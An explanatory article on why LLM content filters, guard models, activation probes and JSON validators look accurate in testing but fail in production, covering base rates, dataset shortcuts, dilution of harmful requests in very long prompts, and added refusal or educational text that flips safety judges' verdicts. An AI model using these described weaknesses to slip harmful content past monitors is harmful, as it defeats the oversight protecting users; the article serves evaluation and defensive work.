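# Why content filters and structured-output validators pass testing and fail in production

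## What content filters and output validators do

Companies that build products on large language models usually place automatic checks around the model. A content filter checks a prompt or reply and either passes or blocks it. A validator checks whether an output has the form the next program needs, such as a number for a price. Both kinds of check can score almost perfectly in tests and then, with real users, miss harmful text, block harmless text or throw away good data. Real messages are often longer than the test messages, and some arrive in formats that nobody tested.

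### One request from start to finish

In a hypothetical shop, an online assistant handles refunds. A customer writes that the kettle from order 4417 arrived broken and asks for their money back.

The input filter receives this message and returns a verdict of pass or flagged, often with a category and a score. On Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service for running language models, the filter checks the message against several policies at once, including denied topics, banned words and personal data. If the message violates a policy, Bedrock discards the model's work and sends back a message that the shop wrote in advance, according to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, the company's cloud service instead responds to a blocked prompt with an HTTP 400 error, the web's general code for a bad request, and the shop's software has to work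 out what to tell the customer.

If the message passes, the model receives it together with the shop's instructions and returns text. A payment program will use the reply, so the instructions ask for structured output, here in JSON, a plain-text notation for named fields:

`{"action": "refund", "order_id": 4417, "amount": 39.90}`

The output filter receives the model's reply as a string of characters, sometimes along with the conversation that led to it, and passes it on unchanged, alters it or withholds it. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes three options for operators: blocking the text, masking personal details with tags such as {NAME}, and a detect mode that records what the filter found without changing the text. Microsoft's service marks a withheld reply by setting its finish_reason field to "content_filter". When that service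 streams a reply piece by piece, the user may see the first half before the filter stops the rest.

Next, the parser turns the string into fields for the action, order number and amount. The validator compares those fields with a schema (a formal description of the fields, types and values that the output may contain) and either accepts them or returns an error. The receiving program, here the payment system, gets the accepted fields and pays out 39.90.

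Perhaps no person reads this output. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) contrasts such uses with older language tasks, whose output went to human readers. A stray comma in a refund order may stop a payment program, though a person would ignore it.

### Kinds of filter

The simplest filter is a pattern rule, which searches text for a fixed pattern such as an email address or a word on a banned list. *Post-LLM guardrail with hard-rule overrides*, a code recipe from the workflow software company Temporal, applies such rules after a language model has given its verdict. The rules block a cheerful product review that ends with an email address, whatever the model's verdict. Because a rule checks only for the pattern, it gives the same answer every time but cannot distinguish a spammer's address from one that a customer leaves for a delivery query.

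A trained classifier is a model that has learned from labelled examples to score new text. OpenAI's moderation service returns an overall flag and, for each category of harm, a yes or no and a score between 0 and 1. In the company's example, a frame from a war film scores above 0.8 for violence. Microsoft's classifiers sort text into four severity levels, from safe to high, and the customer chooses the level at which blocking starts. Vocabulary alone should not determine the rating. For example, Microsoft lists "Thanks, I had a blast! You are the bomb!" as text that belongs at the safe level for violence.

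A guard model is a language model that a developer has trained or prompted to act as a content filter. Meta's Llama Guard 2, as *ExpGuard* (2026) describes it, generates "safe" or "unsafe" and names the categories that the text violates. Because this verdict is text, other code has to read it before the product can act on it. A common error in guard models is to judge a prompt by its keywords instead of its intent. A question about malware, for example, may come from a criminal or from someone defending a company's network. In *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), the company Astroware AI tried to correct this error by training its guard model on pairs of prompts that share a topic and vocabulary and differ only in intent.

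A probe is a small classifier whose input is a language model's activations rather than text. Activations are the numbers the model computes for every token (a word or a fragment of one) as it processes a prompt. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) uses the simplest kind of probe as a baseline. This probe multiplies each token's activations by a set of learned weights and averages the results over the whole prompt. If the average, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, exceeds a set value, the probe flags the prompt. The model has to compute the activations anyway, so a probe adds very little computation. The paper puts it at less than a ten-thousandth of what it takes to ask a language model for a verdict.

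Large providers combine these types. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Anthropic in which a probe screens every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. Because a flag from the probe leads to a second check rather than a refusal, the system can tolerate more false alarms from the probe. Kramár and colleagues use a similar arrangement. They accept the probe's result when its score is very high or very low and send the cases in between to a language model, about 8% of the total in one configuration. The combination made fewer errors than either the probe or the language model alone, though the error bars were wide.

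### Kinds of validator

The most basic validator is a parse check, which tests whether the text can be read as JSON. A missing closing brace is enough to fail it. OpenAI's JSON mode is meant to ensure only that the output parses, so the output may contain any fields.

A schema check goes further than parsing. If the shop's schema requires a number in the amount field, `{"amount": "all of it"}` parses but fails the schema check. Schemas can also set the length of a list or the pattern a piece of text must follow. Geng and colleagues checked each model output with an ordinary software library that compares JSON with its schema, and a product can do the same.

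Constrained decoding enforces the required format during generation by excluding, at each step, the tokens that would break it. After `"amount":`, for example, the model can produce only a token that begins a number. Providers differ in how much of a schema they enforce this way. AWS's *Get validated JSON results from models* lists minimum and maximum values as unsupported, and Bedrock immediately returns an error for any schema that contains an unsupported feature. OpenAI's equivalent accepts these limits, except on fine-tuned models. A shop using Bedrock can therefore use the schema to require that the refund be a number, but needs its own code to check that the number is below 500.

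Only a check on meaning can catch some errors. The refund for order 4417 might be valid JSON, satisfy the schema and still be ten times the price of the kettle. The shop has to look up the order and compare the amounts to catch this. OpenAI warns that its schema-conforming outputs can still contain mistakes, and that a model may invent values to fill the fields when the user's message is unrelated to them.

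### Thresholds and error rates

Most filters give each item a score and flag it if the score is at or above a threshold that somebody has chosen. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that the filter flags, and the false-negative rate is the share of harmful items that it lets through. Raising the threshold generally lowers the false-positive rate and raises the false-negative rate.

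The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Google's *Classification*, a teaching page on these measures, gives the example of a spam filter. Someone who would rather see some spam than lose a business email should accept more missed spam. Kramár and colleagues weight the errors explicitly: 50 for a false alarm on ordinary traffic, 5 for a missed attack, and 2 for a false alarm on a harmless security question that resembles an attack. The first weight is so large because nearly all traffic is ordinary. In some of its experiments, Anthropic's team started from a target flag rate instead, choosing the threshold at which a classifier would flag 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations.

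Both rates depend on the data as well as the filter. When Kramár and colleagues prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash to act as a filter for cyberattack requests, it flagged 0.3% of ordinary short prompts but 14% of the harmless security questions. Its false-positive rate could therefore be either figure, or anything between, depending on who is using it. The measured rates also depend on how the data is labelled. *GLiGuard* (2026) attributes a notable portion of its guard model's false positives to test items that a reasonable reviewer might also have flagged.

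AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a filter scores a randomly chosen harmful item higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random scoring gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. Because AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, it is useful for comparing two filters but a poor guide to how either will behave once installed. If every harmful item scores between 0.6 and 0.8 and every harmless item scores below 0.5, the AUROC is 1.0, but a filter with its threshold set at 0.9 catches nothing. A threshold that suits one version of a model may also not suit the next.

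Checks can also fail by not running. A system fails open when it wrongly lets something through, and fails closed when it wrongly stops something. Microsoft documents that its filter can fail open. If the filter is down or too slow, the request still completes, unfiltered, with the normal success code, and the only sign is an error message in a field that the customer's software has to check. OpenAI's moderation service can return an error instead of scores. The company's sample code then halts, so it fails closed, but code written to continue unless content is flagged would fail open.

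### A million requests

A filter with a low false positive rate can still be wrong about most of the requests it flags, because harmful requests are rare. For example, a hypothetical product receives 1,000,000 requests a day, of which 200 are harmful. Its filter catches 70% of the harmful requests and flags 1% of the harmless ones, so each day it flags 140 harmful requests and 9,998 harmless ones.

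| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 140 | 9,998 | 10,138 |
| Passed | 60 | 989,802 | 989,862 |
| Total | 200 | 999,800 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 10,138 flags, 140 (about 1.4%) are correct. A reviewer checking them by hand would read about 72 flagged messages for each harmful one.

On a test set of 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts, the same filter flags 140 of the harmful prompts and 2 of the harmless ones, so 98.6% of its flags are correct. Its error rates are the same as before, and only the proportion of harmful prompts has changed. A tester who saw only this result would have no reason to expect the earlier one.

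Working systems can do much better than 1%. Cunningham and colleagues' combined system flagged 0.05% of Anthropic's live traffic, compared with 0.38% for an earlier version. Over a million requests, that is 500 flags instead of 3,800. But if harmful requests were as rare as in the invented example, at most 200 of those 500 flags could be correct.

### Familiar forms

The arithmetic so far has assumed that the two error rates are constant. They stay constant only while the data keep the form the check was designed for, and each stage depends on the one before it to supply that form. The shop's parser needs a complete JSON object, but it gets only part of one if the output filter interrupts the model midway. If the model declines to answer, OpenAI's service puts the refusal in a separate field, because a refusal need not follow the schema, and a program that looks only for an order number finds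 none. Filters also depend on the form of their input. Microsoft trained and tested its text classifiers in eight languages and cautions that quality may vary in others.

A test set mostly contains the familiar forms, since its makers collected it before the unfamiliar ones turned up. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (June 2026) reports tests on datasets available in September 2024. The choice of test set can matter more than the choice of filter. *RealGuard* (2026) reports that the guard model Llama Guard 4 gets an F1 score of 98 out of 100 on SimpleSafetyTests, a set of simple test prompts, and 51 on ToxicChat, a set of conversational examples. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of harmful items caught, so some of the gap may come from the mix of harmful and harmless prompts, for the same reason as in the million requests.

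Kramár and colleagues isolated the effect of a change in form more cleanly, because they measured only misses. Their plain averaging probe, trained without any very long prompts, missed 14% of short attack prompts. It missed 99% when the harmful request sat inside a very long prompt full of ordinary code. Averaging explains most of this increase, because a few alarming tokens hardly change a mean taken over hundreds of thousands. A redesigned probe, also trained without long prompts, scores short stretches of text and keeps the highest score. It missed 3% of the long attacks.

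## Why test scores overstate performance on live traffic

### Rare inputs

Suppose that one request in 10,000 reaches the shop's assistant in an odd form, such as a table pasted from a spreadsheet, and that the filter handles this form badly. A tester who draws 1,000 requests at random from live traffic will probably never find out. If a form has frequency p, the chance that it appears at least once among n test cases is

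`1 − (1 − p)ⁿ`

because each case lacks the form with probability 1 − p, and all n cases have to lack it for the form to stay hidden. With p = 1/10,000 and n = 1,000, the chance is about 9.5%. A service with 1,000,000 requests a day meets the same form about 100 times a day.

A tester needs about 30,000 randomly sampled cases for a 95% chance of seeing even one example of a form that appears once in 10,000 inputs. One example is also too few to estimate an error rate. If the filter fails on half of all such inputs, it still has an even chance of handling a single example correctly.

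There may be many odd forms. If 1,000 of them each appear in one of every 10,000 messages, together they make up a tenth of the traffic, but a test of 1,000 cases will contain only about 95 of them. The test still gives a fair estimate of the overall error rate, because about 100 of its cases have an odd form. But it can't show which forms fail every time, and that matters a great deal to a customer whose software sends every message in one of those forms.

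All this assumes that the test is a random sample of live traffic. Developers often test on published collections of prompts instead. A form that is common in live traffic may be absent from these collections, and adding more cases from them will not reveal it. Researchers call this a distribution shift, a difference between the data used to build or test a check and the data the check receives in use.

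### Dataset shortcuts

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured how much higher a probe for detecting malicious prompts scores when its test data comes from the same sources as its training data. The study pooled 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts include direct requests for harmful help, jailbreaks, which are meant to get around a model's safety training, and prompt injections, which hide instructions in an email or document that the model will read. The harmless prompts come from sources such as the Enron email archive and sets of ordinary chatbot questions. The main filter was a linear probe on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta.

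Testers usually evaluate such a probe by cross-validation. They shuffle all the prompts together, split them into five parts, train on four and test on the fifth, and repeat until every part has served as the test. The probe's AUROC was 0.996 under this method. Fomin then used leave-one-dataset-out testing, which means training on all the datasets except one and testing on that one. The AUROC fell to 0.912. A random harmful prompt scored below a random harmless one about once in 250 comparisons under cross-validation and about once in 11 on unseen datasets. For probes on three other open models, the AUROC fell by between 8.0 and 16.5 points.

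The loss varied a lot by dataset. Six of the datasets have an official test portion, so accuracy can be compared with and without the rest of that dataset in training.

| Dataset | Accuracy, same source in training | Accuracy, source held out | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGuard | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |
| Deepset | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| Enron | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| Qualifire | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
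| Mosscap | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| Jayavibhav | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |

The two accuracy columns use different samples of each dataset, so small gaps between them mean little. Every message in the Enron row is harmless, so any error there is a false alarm. A probe trained on some Enron emails flagged 0.8% of the others, while a probe trained without any flagged 17.4%. A company that uses such a filter on its own mail should expect a false-alarm rate closer to the higher figure, unless the training data included its mail.

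One likely reason is that the probe learns to recognise datasets. Six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones, so any trait that identifies one of these datasets also reveals the label. If every training email with a certain layout comes from Enron, a probe can learn that the layout means "harmless" without lowering its cross-validation score. The datasets are easy to tell apart. Fomin trained a classifier to name the dataset a prompt came from, and it was right 96.6% of the time, compared with about 5.6% for guessing. That classifier used features that a second network extracts from the activations, and on the raw activations it was right 89.1% of the time.

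It is harder to establish whether the probe relies on these marks. Among the 50 features with the most weight, Fomin found 14 whose influence depended on whether a particular dataset was in the training data. Deleting all 14 changed the AUROC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features compensated, and Fomin does not claim that shortcuts cause the gap. Single-label datasets can't fully explain the gap either, since it averaged 12.5 points on five datasets that mix harmful and harmless prompts.

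Seven standard remedies changed the overall result by between −1.75 and +0.7 points. They included giving small datasets more weight, balancing the kinds of attack, and training the probe against an opponent that tries to guess the dataset. Fomin got the worst result by removing the 16 directions in the activations that best separate the datasets. This lowered overall accuracy by 1.75 points, while removing 16 random directions barely changed it. Removing the dataset-separating directions raised detection by 21 points on one set of injections in emails but lowered it by 34 points on a set of injections in the results of software tools. Some of the information that identifies the source also seems to identify the harm, so removing it can weaken detection.

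Even leave-one-dataset-out testing can overstate a filter's accuracy, because the training data may include a dataset very similar to the one held back. AdvBench and HarmBench, for example, both consist of plain harmful requests. When Fomin held back both instead of one at a time, accuracy on them fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. The best threshold also varied by dataset, from 0.01 to 0.73, so a team that sets its threshold on test data is also fitting the threshold to the source of that data.

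### A detector trained on human posts

Zhang and Ren (2025), in *Challenges and Remedies of Domain-Specific Classifiers as LLM Guardrails*, describe a self-harm filter at IBM that ran into this problem. It was trained on posts from two Reddit forums, with those from SuicideWatch labeled as self-harm and those from a forum for teenagers labeled as harmless. Each label had a single source, which made it especially easy for the filter to learn to tell the forums apart instead of detecting self-harm. On held-out posts from the same forums, the filter was 97.15% accurate and missed 3.97% of the self-harm posts.

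The team then ran the detector on 20,000 entries from IBM's logs of people using language models. Accuracy rose to 99.35%, but the detector missed 64.04% of the self-harm content.

Both figures are possible because self-harm content was so rare. The published percentages imply that it appeared in 89 of the 20,000 entries. The detector flagged 106 entries, 32 of them correctly, and missed the other 57 that contained self-harm content. A program that never flagged anything would have been about 99.6% accurate. The detector's real performance was probably somewhat worse, since Zhang and Ren kept only the entries on which all five of their annotators agreed, which removed the ambiguous ones.

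They suspected that this was because language models are used for far more topics than the two forums cover, and because machine text differs from human text. To test the second idea, they had a language model paraphrase the forum posts and ran the original detector on the results. It missed 30.15% of the paraphrased self-harm posts, compared with 3.97% of the originals, while its false-positive rate barely changed. By an automatic measure of similarity, nearly all the paraphrases kept their meaning. But one of the published examples drops several sentences of the original, so some of the extra misses may be paraphrases that left out the self-harm content.

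To fix the detector, Zhang and Ren collected its false alarms from the logs and added them to the training data as a third class of neutral text. The retrained detector caught 83 of the 89 entries and raised only 18 false alarms. This is a large improvement, but the new training examples came from the same logs as the test entries, so the detector was again tested on a familiar source. Oddly, adding harmless examples also cut the misses from 57 to 6, which the paper doesn't explain.

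### Longer prompts

The cause of failures on long prompts is easier to identify. Kramár and colleagues trained their probes for cyberattack requests on 3,175 prompts, none very long. In the tests, long harmless prompts padded with ordinary code averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

A probe has to turn one score per token into one score per prompt, a step known as pooling. The simplest probe takes the mean:

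`score = (1/n) Σⱼ w·xⱼ`

Here xⱼ is the activations at token j, w is the learned weights and n is the number of tokens. Suppose the 50 tokens of a harmful request each score 4 and all other tokens score 0. The mean score is 2 in a prompt of 100 tokens, but about 0.0002 in a prompt of 900,000 tokens. This dilution is why the share of attacks the probe missed rose from 14% to 99%.

An attention probe takes a weighted mean, and learns which tokens deserve more weight:

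`score = Σⱼ aⱼ(v·yⱼ) / Σⱼ aⱼ, with aⱼ = exp(q·yⱼ)`

In this formula, yⱼ is the result of passing the activations through a small neural network, v gives each token its score, and q gives it its weight. The full version adds up several such means, each with its own v and q. Even if each of the 50 harmful tokens weighs a thousand times as much as an ordinary one, together they hold only about 5% of the total weight in a prompt of 900,000 tokens. The attention probe missed 87.88% of the long attacks.

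The obvious alternative is to take the highest-scoring token and ignore the rest. The paper's MultiMax probe does this for several scoring rules, numbered h, and adds the results:

`score = Σₕ maxⱼ (vₕ·yⱼ)`

Extra code around the request can no longer dilute its score. But longer harmless prompts have more chances to contain a token that scores too high, so the formula for rare inputs applies again. If one harmless token in a million scores too high, and tokens are independent, a 1,000-token prompt sets off a false alarm 0.1% of the time and a 900,000-token prompt does so 59% of the time. Three MultiMax variants missed at most 0.4% of long attacks but flagged 8%, 44% and 82% of long harmless prompts.

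The redesigned probe that keeps the highest-scoring stretch of text is a compromise. Each stretch is a window of ten neighbouring tokens, scored by its attention-weighted mean:

`score = maxₜ ( Σⱼ aⱼ(v·yⱼ) / Σⱼ aⱼ ), with j running from t − 9 to t`

Nine neighbours usually outweigh one freak token, while a harmful sentence fills the whole window.

| Filter | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
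|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Attention, with long prompts in training | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% |
| MultiMax, best of the three variants | 15.31% | 0.4% | 7.76% |
| MultiMax, worst of the three variants | 9.51% | 0.0% | 82.14% |
| Windows of ten tokens | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 8.58% | 6.06% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, prompted | 11.37% | 55.41% | 0.2% |

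Training on long prompts also works, as the third row shows, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. The activations for prompts of up to a million tokens don't fit in the chips' memory, so the team had to build a system to move them in and out. Trained this way, the attention probe reached a weighted error of 2.38% over all the tests, against 2.64% for the window probe. That improvement may be worthwhile for a team that can afford to train a probe this way once, but trying hundreds of designs would probably be too expensive.

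Neither repair helped much with other shifts. The training data contained only 41 attacks that build up over several messages. In the test, the window probe missed 26% of such attacks, and the attention probe with long training missed 29%. Both did even worse on attacks that a language model had rewritten as stories.

A different kind of fix is a cascade, in which a language model reads only the prompts with middling probe scores. A cascade using Gemini 2.5 Flash cost about a fiftieth as much as Flash alone. The paper's main text gives the share of prompts Flash had to read as 8%, but an appendix gives it as about 3%. Sending Flash more prompts would not have helped, and beyond a certain point it raised the error, because Flash got some prompts wrong that the probe had gotten right.

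If averaging dilutes an attack until its score looks harmless, the cascade passes it without a second check. A cascade therefore needs a probe whose errors mostly fall near the middle of the scale, which a mean over 900,000 tokens doesn't provide. It also needs a language model that can handle long inputs, which Flash Lite could not.

### Public prompts and new ones

Guard models can also lose accuracy on new prompts, even though they read the text itself and were trained on far more varied data than these probes. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. The most accurate model on the public prompts, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, fell from 91.0% on those prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B lost only 6.5 points, from 56.2%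 to 49.7%.

Some of these gaps come from the mix of prompts. The public set has 800 harmful prompts and 500 harmless ones, while the new set has 135 harmful and 10 harmless. A guard that passes almost everything will therefore score much lower on the new set, even if it catches the same share of harmful prompts in both. Young's totals can be used to estimate that share for each guard in each set. The ranges below allow for every possible result on the ten harmless new prompts.

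| Guard | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful caught, public | Harmful caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |

Qwen3Guard-8B's drop is real. Meta's LlamaGuard-3-8B appears to lose 26 points, but it caught about a fifth of the harmful prompts in both sets. The Granite guard's small gap nearly disappears.

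Young considers two explanations for a real fall in performance. One is contamination: the public prompts were in the guard's training data, and the guard has in effect memorised the answers. The other is overfitting to a style, because public test prompts tend to ask bluntly for something harmful and a guard can learn to recognise bluntness. New prompts in the old style would separate the two, since a contaminated guard would do worse on them and a guard that had only overfitted to the style would not. But many of the 145 new prompts also changed the style, putting the request in the language of business or research. Young accepts that the study can't prove contamination.

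The new prompts have problems too. There are only 145 of them, so the margin of error is about 8 points either way. That is small next to a fall of 57 points, but larger than the whole Granite gap. Several categories contain only ten prompts, so a single prompt moves a category's result by ten points. Young wrote the prompts in styles that seemed likely to succeed, so they are a poor sample of what ordinary users send. Some of the labels are also debatable. In one prompt, a customer who missed a return deadline because of a death in the family asks for help getting a refund. The paper labels this social engineering, but most shops would want their filter to let it through.

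Young concludes that guards should be judged mainly on their ability to generalise, rather than on overall accuracy. Taken literally, this would reward bad guards, because one that guessed at random would have no gap between its accuracy on test prompts and on new ones. The Granite guard with the smallest gap also blocked about a third of harmless prompts, and it sometimes answered a prompt instead of classifying it. Buyers need the error rates on new prompts, where even the most accurate guard was right only 51.0% of the time.

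Steady accuracy across different instructions doesn't reliably identify a guard that generalises. Young tested five guards with seven sets of instructions and suggests that steadier guards may do better in real use. But the steadiest, Qwen3Guard-8B, whose accuracy varied by only one point, had the largest gap between public and new prompts.

### The best score in a test

Teams usually test several filters and install the one with the highest score. That score tends to overstate the filter's performance, even when the test data are a fair sample. Suppose ten filters each catch exactly 80% of harmful prompts in the long run, and a team tests them on 200 harmful prompts. By chance alone, each filter's measured rate will typically be off by about 3 points. If these errors are independent, the highest of the ten rates will average about 84%, which is 4 points above the rate the installed filter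 will achieve in the long run. This effect, which decision theorists call the optimizer's curse, grows with the number of filters compared and shrinks with the size of the test.

Choosing a model by its test score makes that score too optimistic. When Kramár and colleagues built probes for Gemini, they trained each design 100 times from different random starting points and kept the version that did best on validation data, a separate set used only for making such choices. For one design, the chosen version had a test error of 3.5%, while the luckiest of the 100 had a test error of 1.8%. A team that used the test data both to choose a version and to report its error would therefore have published a figure about half as large. The researchers also had AlphaEvolve, Google's automated search program, try about 2,500 probe designs. They believe that a large early improvement came from "climbing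 randomness", as the search favoured designs that had drawn lucky starting points.

Distribution shift widens the gap between test scores and live performance, because the best candidate on one kind of data may do poorly on another. Bhatti and Vaddina (2026), in *False Floors*, measured this effect in a related problem, choosing which language model should answer risky requests. They compared the model that gave the fewest harmful answers on the test data with the model a team would have picked beforehand using other data. When the two datasets were random halves of the same kind of request, or similar random splits, the first model's rate of harmful answers on the test data was 0.3 to 3 percentage points lower. When the test consisted of categories of harm absent from the earlier data, the difference was 4.5 to 11.3 points. At the top of that range, with 44 models to choose from, there was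 always a model that gave no harmful answers on the test categories, while the model picked beforehand gave them 11% of the time.

The ranking of filters can also change from one dataset to another. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) tested 14 guards on four datasets. A 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen Guard ranked first overall, catching 84% of the harmful prompts. It caught all 103 prompts from HarmBench but only 55% of the 154 from StrongREJECT, another set of forbidden requests. The next four guards caught all 154. StrongREJECT hardly affected the overall ranking because nearly three quarters of the harmful prompts came from one dataset, RealToxicityPrompts.

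All of the harmless prompts also came from RealToxicityPrompts, so the benchmark measures false alarms on only one kind of text, which Harsh and colleagues list as a limitation. The top-ranked guard flagged about 46% of those harmless prompts. A shop that chose this guard for its ranking would still have no figure for how often it flags ordinary customer messages, such as one about a broken kettle.

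## How a change of style or encoding changes the verdict

When a filter does worse on new data, it is hard to say why, because topic, wording and difficulty usually change together. For example, the language models in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) fell to near chance when they had to label replies from unfamiliar attacks and models on a range of topics. In an invariance test, the tester changes the presentation of a text but not its content, runs the filter on both versions and counts the verdicts that change. If a filter passes a complaint about a broken kettle written as a paragraph but flags the same complaint written as a list, the tester knows that one of the verdicts is wrong without having to label either version.

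If a test uses only edits that should leave the verdict unchanged, a filter that passes everything gets a perfect score, so *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) also includes edits that should change the verdict.

Many of these studies test judges, which are language models that label replies as safe or unsafe. Guard models do this too, but researchers use a judge's labels to calculate a score rather than to block replies.

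### Different verdicts on identical input

A verdict can change even when the input doesn't. A language model normally picks each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Verdicts often still vary at temperature zero, even though the model then always picks the most likely token. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the share of changed verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

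In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had four AI judges pick the better of two answers, running each judge ten times at temperature zero. On one benchmark, the rate of changed verdicts ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to between 5% and 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 4.9% of its verdicts, mostly on close calls. Ayyagari suggests, but did not test, that the way cloud providers batch requests may explain this. Providers process many customers' requests together, and computers round numbers as they add them, so a different batch can produce slightly different sums. When two verdicts are almost equally likely, that small difference can change which one the judge gives.

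A filter's noise floor is how often its verdict changes when it is given the same input again. If a filter changes 7% of its verdicts after a rewording and 6% when the input is identical, the rewording has an effect of about one percentage point.

### Text added to a reply

In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) took 600 replies from a public benchmark, half harmful and half refusals. They wrote nine short texts to add to these replies, six meant to make a harmful reply sound safe and three meant to make a refusal sound dangerous. The additions left every byte of the original reply unchanged.

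One of the eight judges was a list of keywords. The other seven used language models, and two of these, Llama Guard 4 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, were guard models. GPT-4o-mini appeared twice, with different grading prompts. The flip rate is the share of replies that a judge got right at first and wrong after the addition.

| Judge | Noise floor | Largest flip rate, harmful replies | Largest flip rate, refusals |
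|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, general prompt | 0.5% | 19.9% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini, content-only prompt | 0.5% | 1.7% | 2.3% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.3% | 12.3% | 1.1% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 4.8% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Qwen-Plus | 0.8% | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.0% | 0.4% | 1.8% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 1.5% | 0.3% | 1.2% |

An added refusal had the largest effect on GPT-4o-mini. It turned 58 of 291 correct "unsafe" verdicts into "safe", and only two replies changed from "safe" to "unsafe". Llama Guard 4 was most sensitive to a claimed educational purpose, which flipped 34 of 277 verdicts but had almost no effect on GPT-4o-mini. No added text raised gpt-oss-safeguard-20b's flip rate above its noise floor. DeepSeek's noise floor was higher than all its flip rates, so its results show only that it is a noisy judge.

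These floors are slightly strict. Zhou and colleagues scored each original three times and counted every reply whose three verdicts did not all agree, whereas an invariance test compares a single pair of verdicts. When three yes-or-no verdicts disagree, they split two to one, so two of the three possible pairs differ. A floor of 1.5% on the three-way count is therefore equivalent to 1% of pairs.

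Only three of the 63 combinations of a language-model judge and an added text had a flip rate above 5%. Some additions helped. With one of them, Llama Guard 4 caught 16 harmful replies that it had missed and still caught all those it had caught before.

Whether the exceptions matter depends on who chooses the text. The average is a reasonable guide to what ordinary customers will encounter, but someone trying to get past a filter needs only one change that works. A company could also make such a change by accident, for example by adding the same legal notice to every reply.

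Rerunning the filter helps only a little. When Zhou and colleagues took the majority of three verdicts, GPT-4o-mini's flip rate fell only from 19.9% to 18.2%. Llama Guard 4 got 11.9% of the replies wrong all three times.

### Tone and claims

Some of the additions arguably change the content, because a reply that announces a refusal contains a claim that the original did not, even if the harmful part is still there. Zhou and colleagues therefore separated additions that only set a tone, such as a warning or an expression of concern, from those that make a new claim. Adding new claims flipped 6.2% of verdicts on GPT-4o-mini and 5.3% on Llama Guard 4. Adding only tone flipped 2.1% and 1.7% on the same two judges, and no more than 0.6% on any other language-model judge.

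So the part of the effect that the objection doesn't apply to is small, though still several times the noise floor on the two sensitive judges. It is also less certain, because no tone-only text had a statistically significant effect in the harmful direction after correction for the number of texts tested.

The larger effects are still errors, because anyone who reads the reply can find the harmful material in it. Human annotators checked 100 changed verdicts and confirmed that 90 were the judge's mistake. In the other ten, the benchmark had labelled a harmful reply as a refusal. One weakness of the study is that the replies came from four old models and about 60% of them stop mid-sentence.

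Changing GPT-4o-mini's grading prompt reduced the effect of the added refusal from 19.9% with the general prompt to 1.7% with the content-only prompt. Under the general prompt, the model judges whether the reply refuses and whether it gives usable harmful help. That prompt already includes a warning that a reply can begin by refusing and still be unsafe. The content-only prompt is shorter. Under it, the model is instructed to ignore tone, disclaimers and framing, and to grade only whether specific, usable harmful content is present.

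GPT-4o-mini judged the same replies under both prompts, so it could evidently recognise the harmful content. Under the general prompt, it gave too much weight to the refusal. Zhou and colleagues did not vary the parts of the prompt one at a time, so it isn't clear which difference between the two prompts mattered most.

Guard models can learn from their training data to overestimate how safe refusals are. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) examined WildGuardMix, a dataset used to train the guard model WildGuard. It contains 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts, all labelled "unharmful". Those labels are probably right, but they mean that WildGuard's training data had no example of a reply that refused but was still harmful. IBM's self-harm filter had a similar problem because all its harmful examples came from one forum.

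Feng and colleagues added refusals to 282 harmful replies. At least one of three refusals flipped WildGuard's verdict on 37.7% of the replies, compared with 0.7% for three unrelated or neutral sentences. Two guards trained on a wider variety of safe replies had their verdicts flipped on about 5%, close to their rates for the neutral sentences.

### Rewritten replies

In an earlier study, *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite 100 whole replies, half of them harmful, as bullet points, as news and as stories. A human annotator labelled the new versions without seeing the old labels, and the two sets of labels matched at least 99% of the time, so the rewriting apparently preserved the harm.

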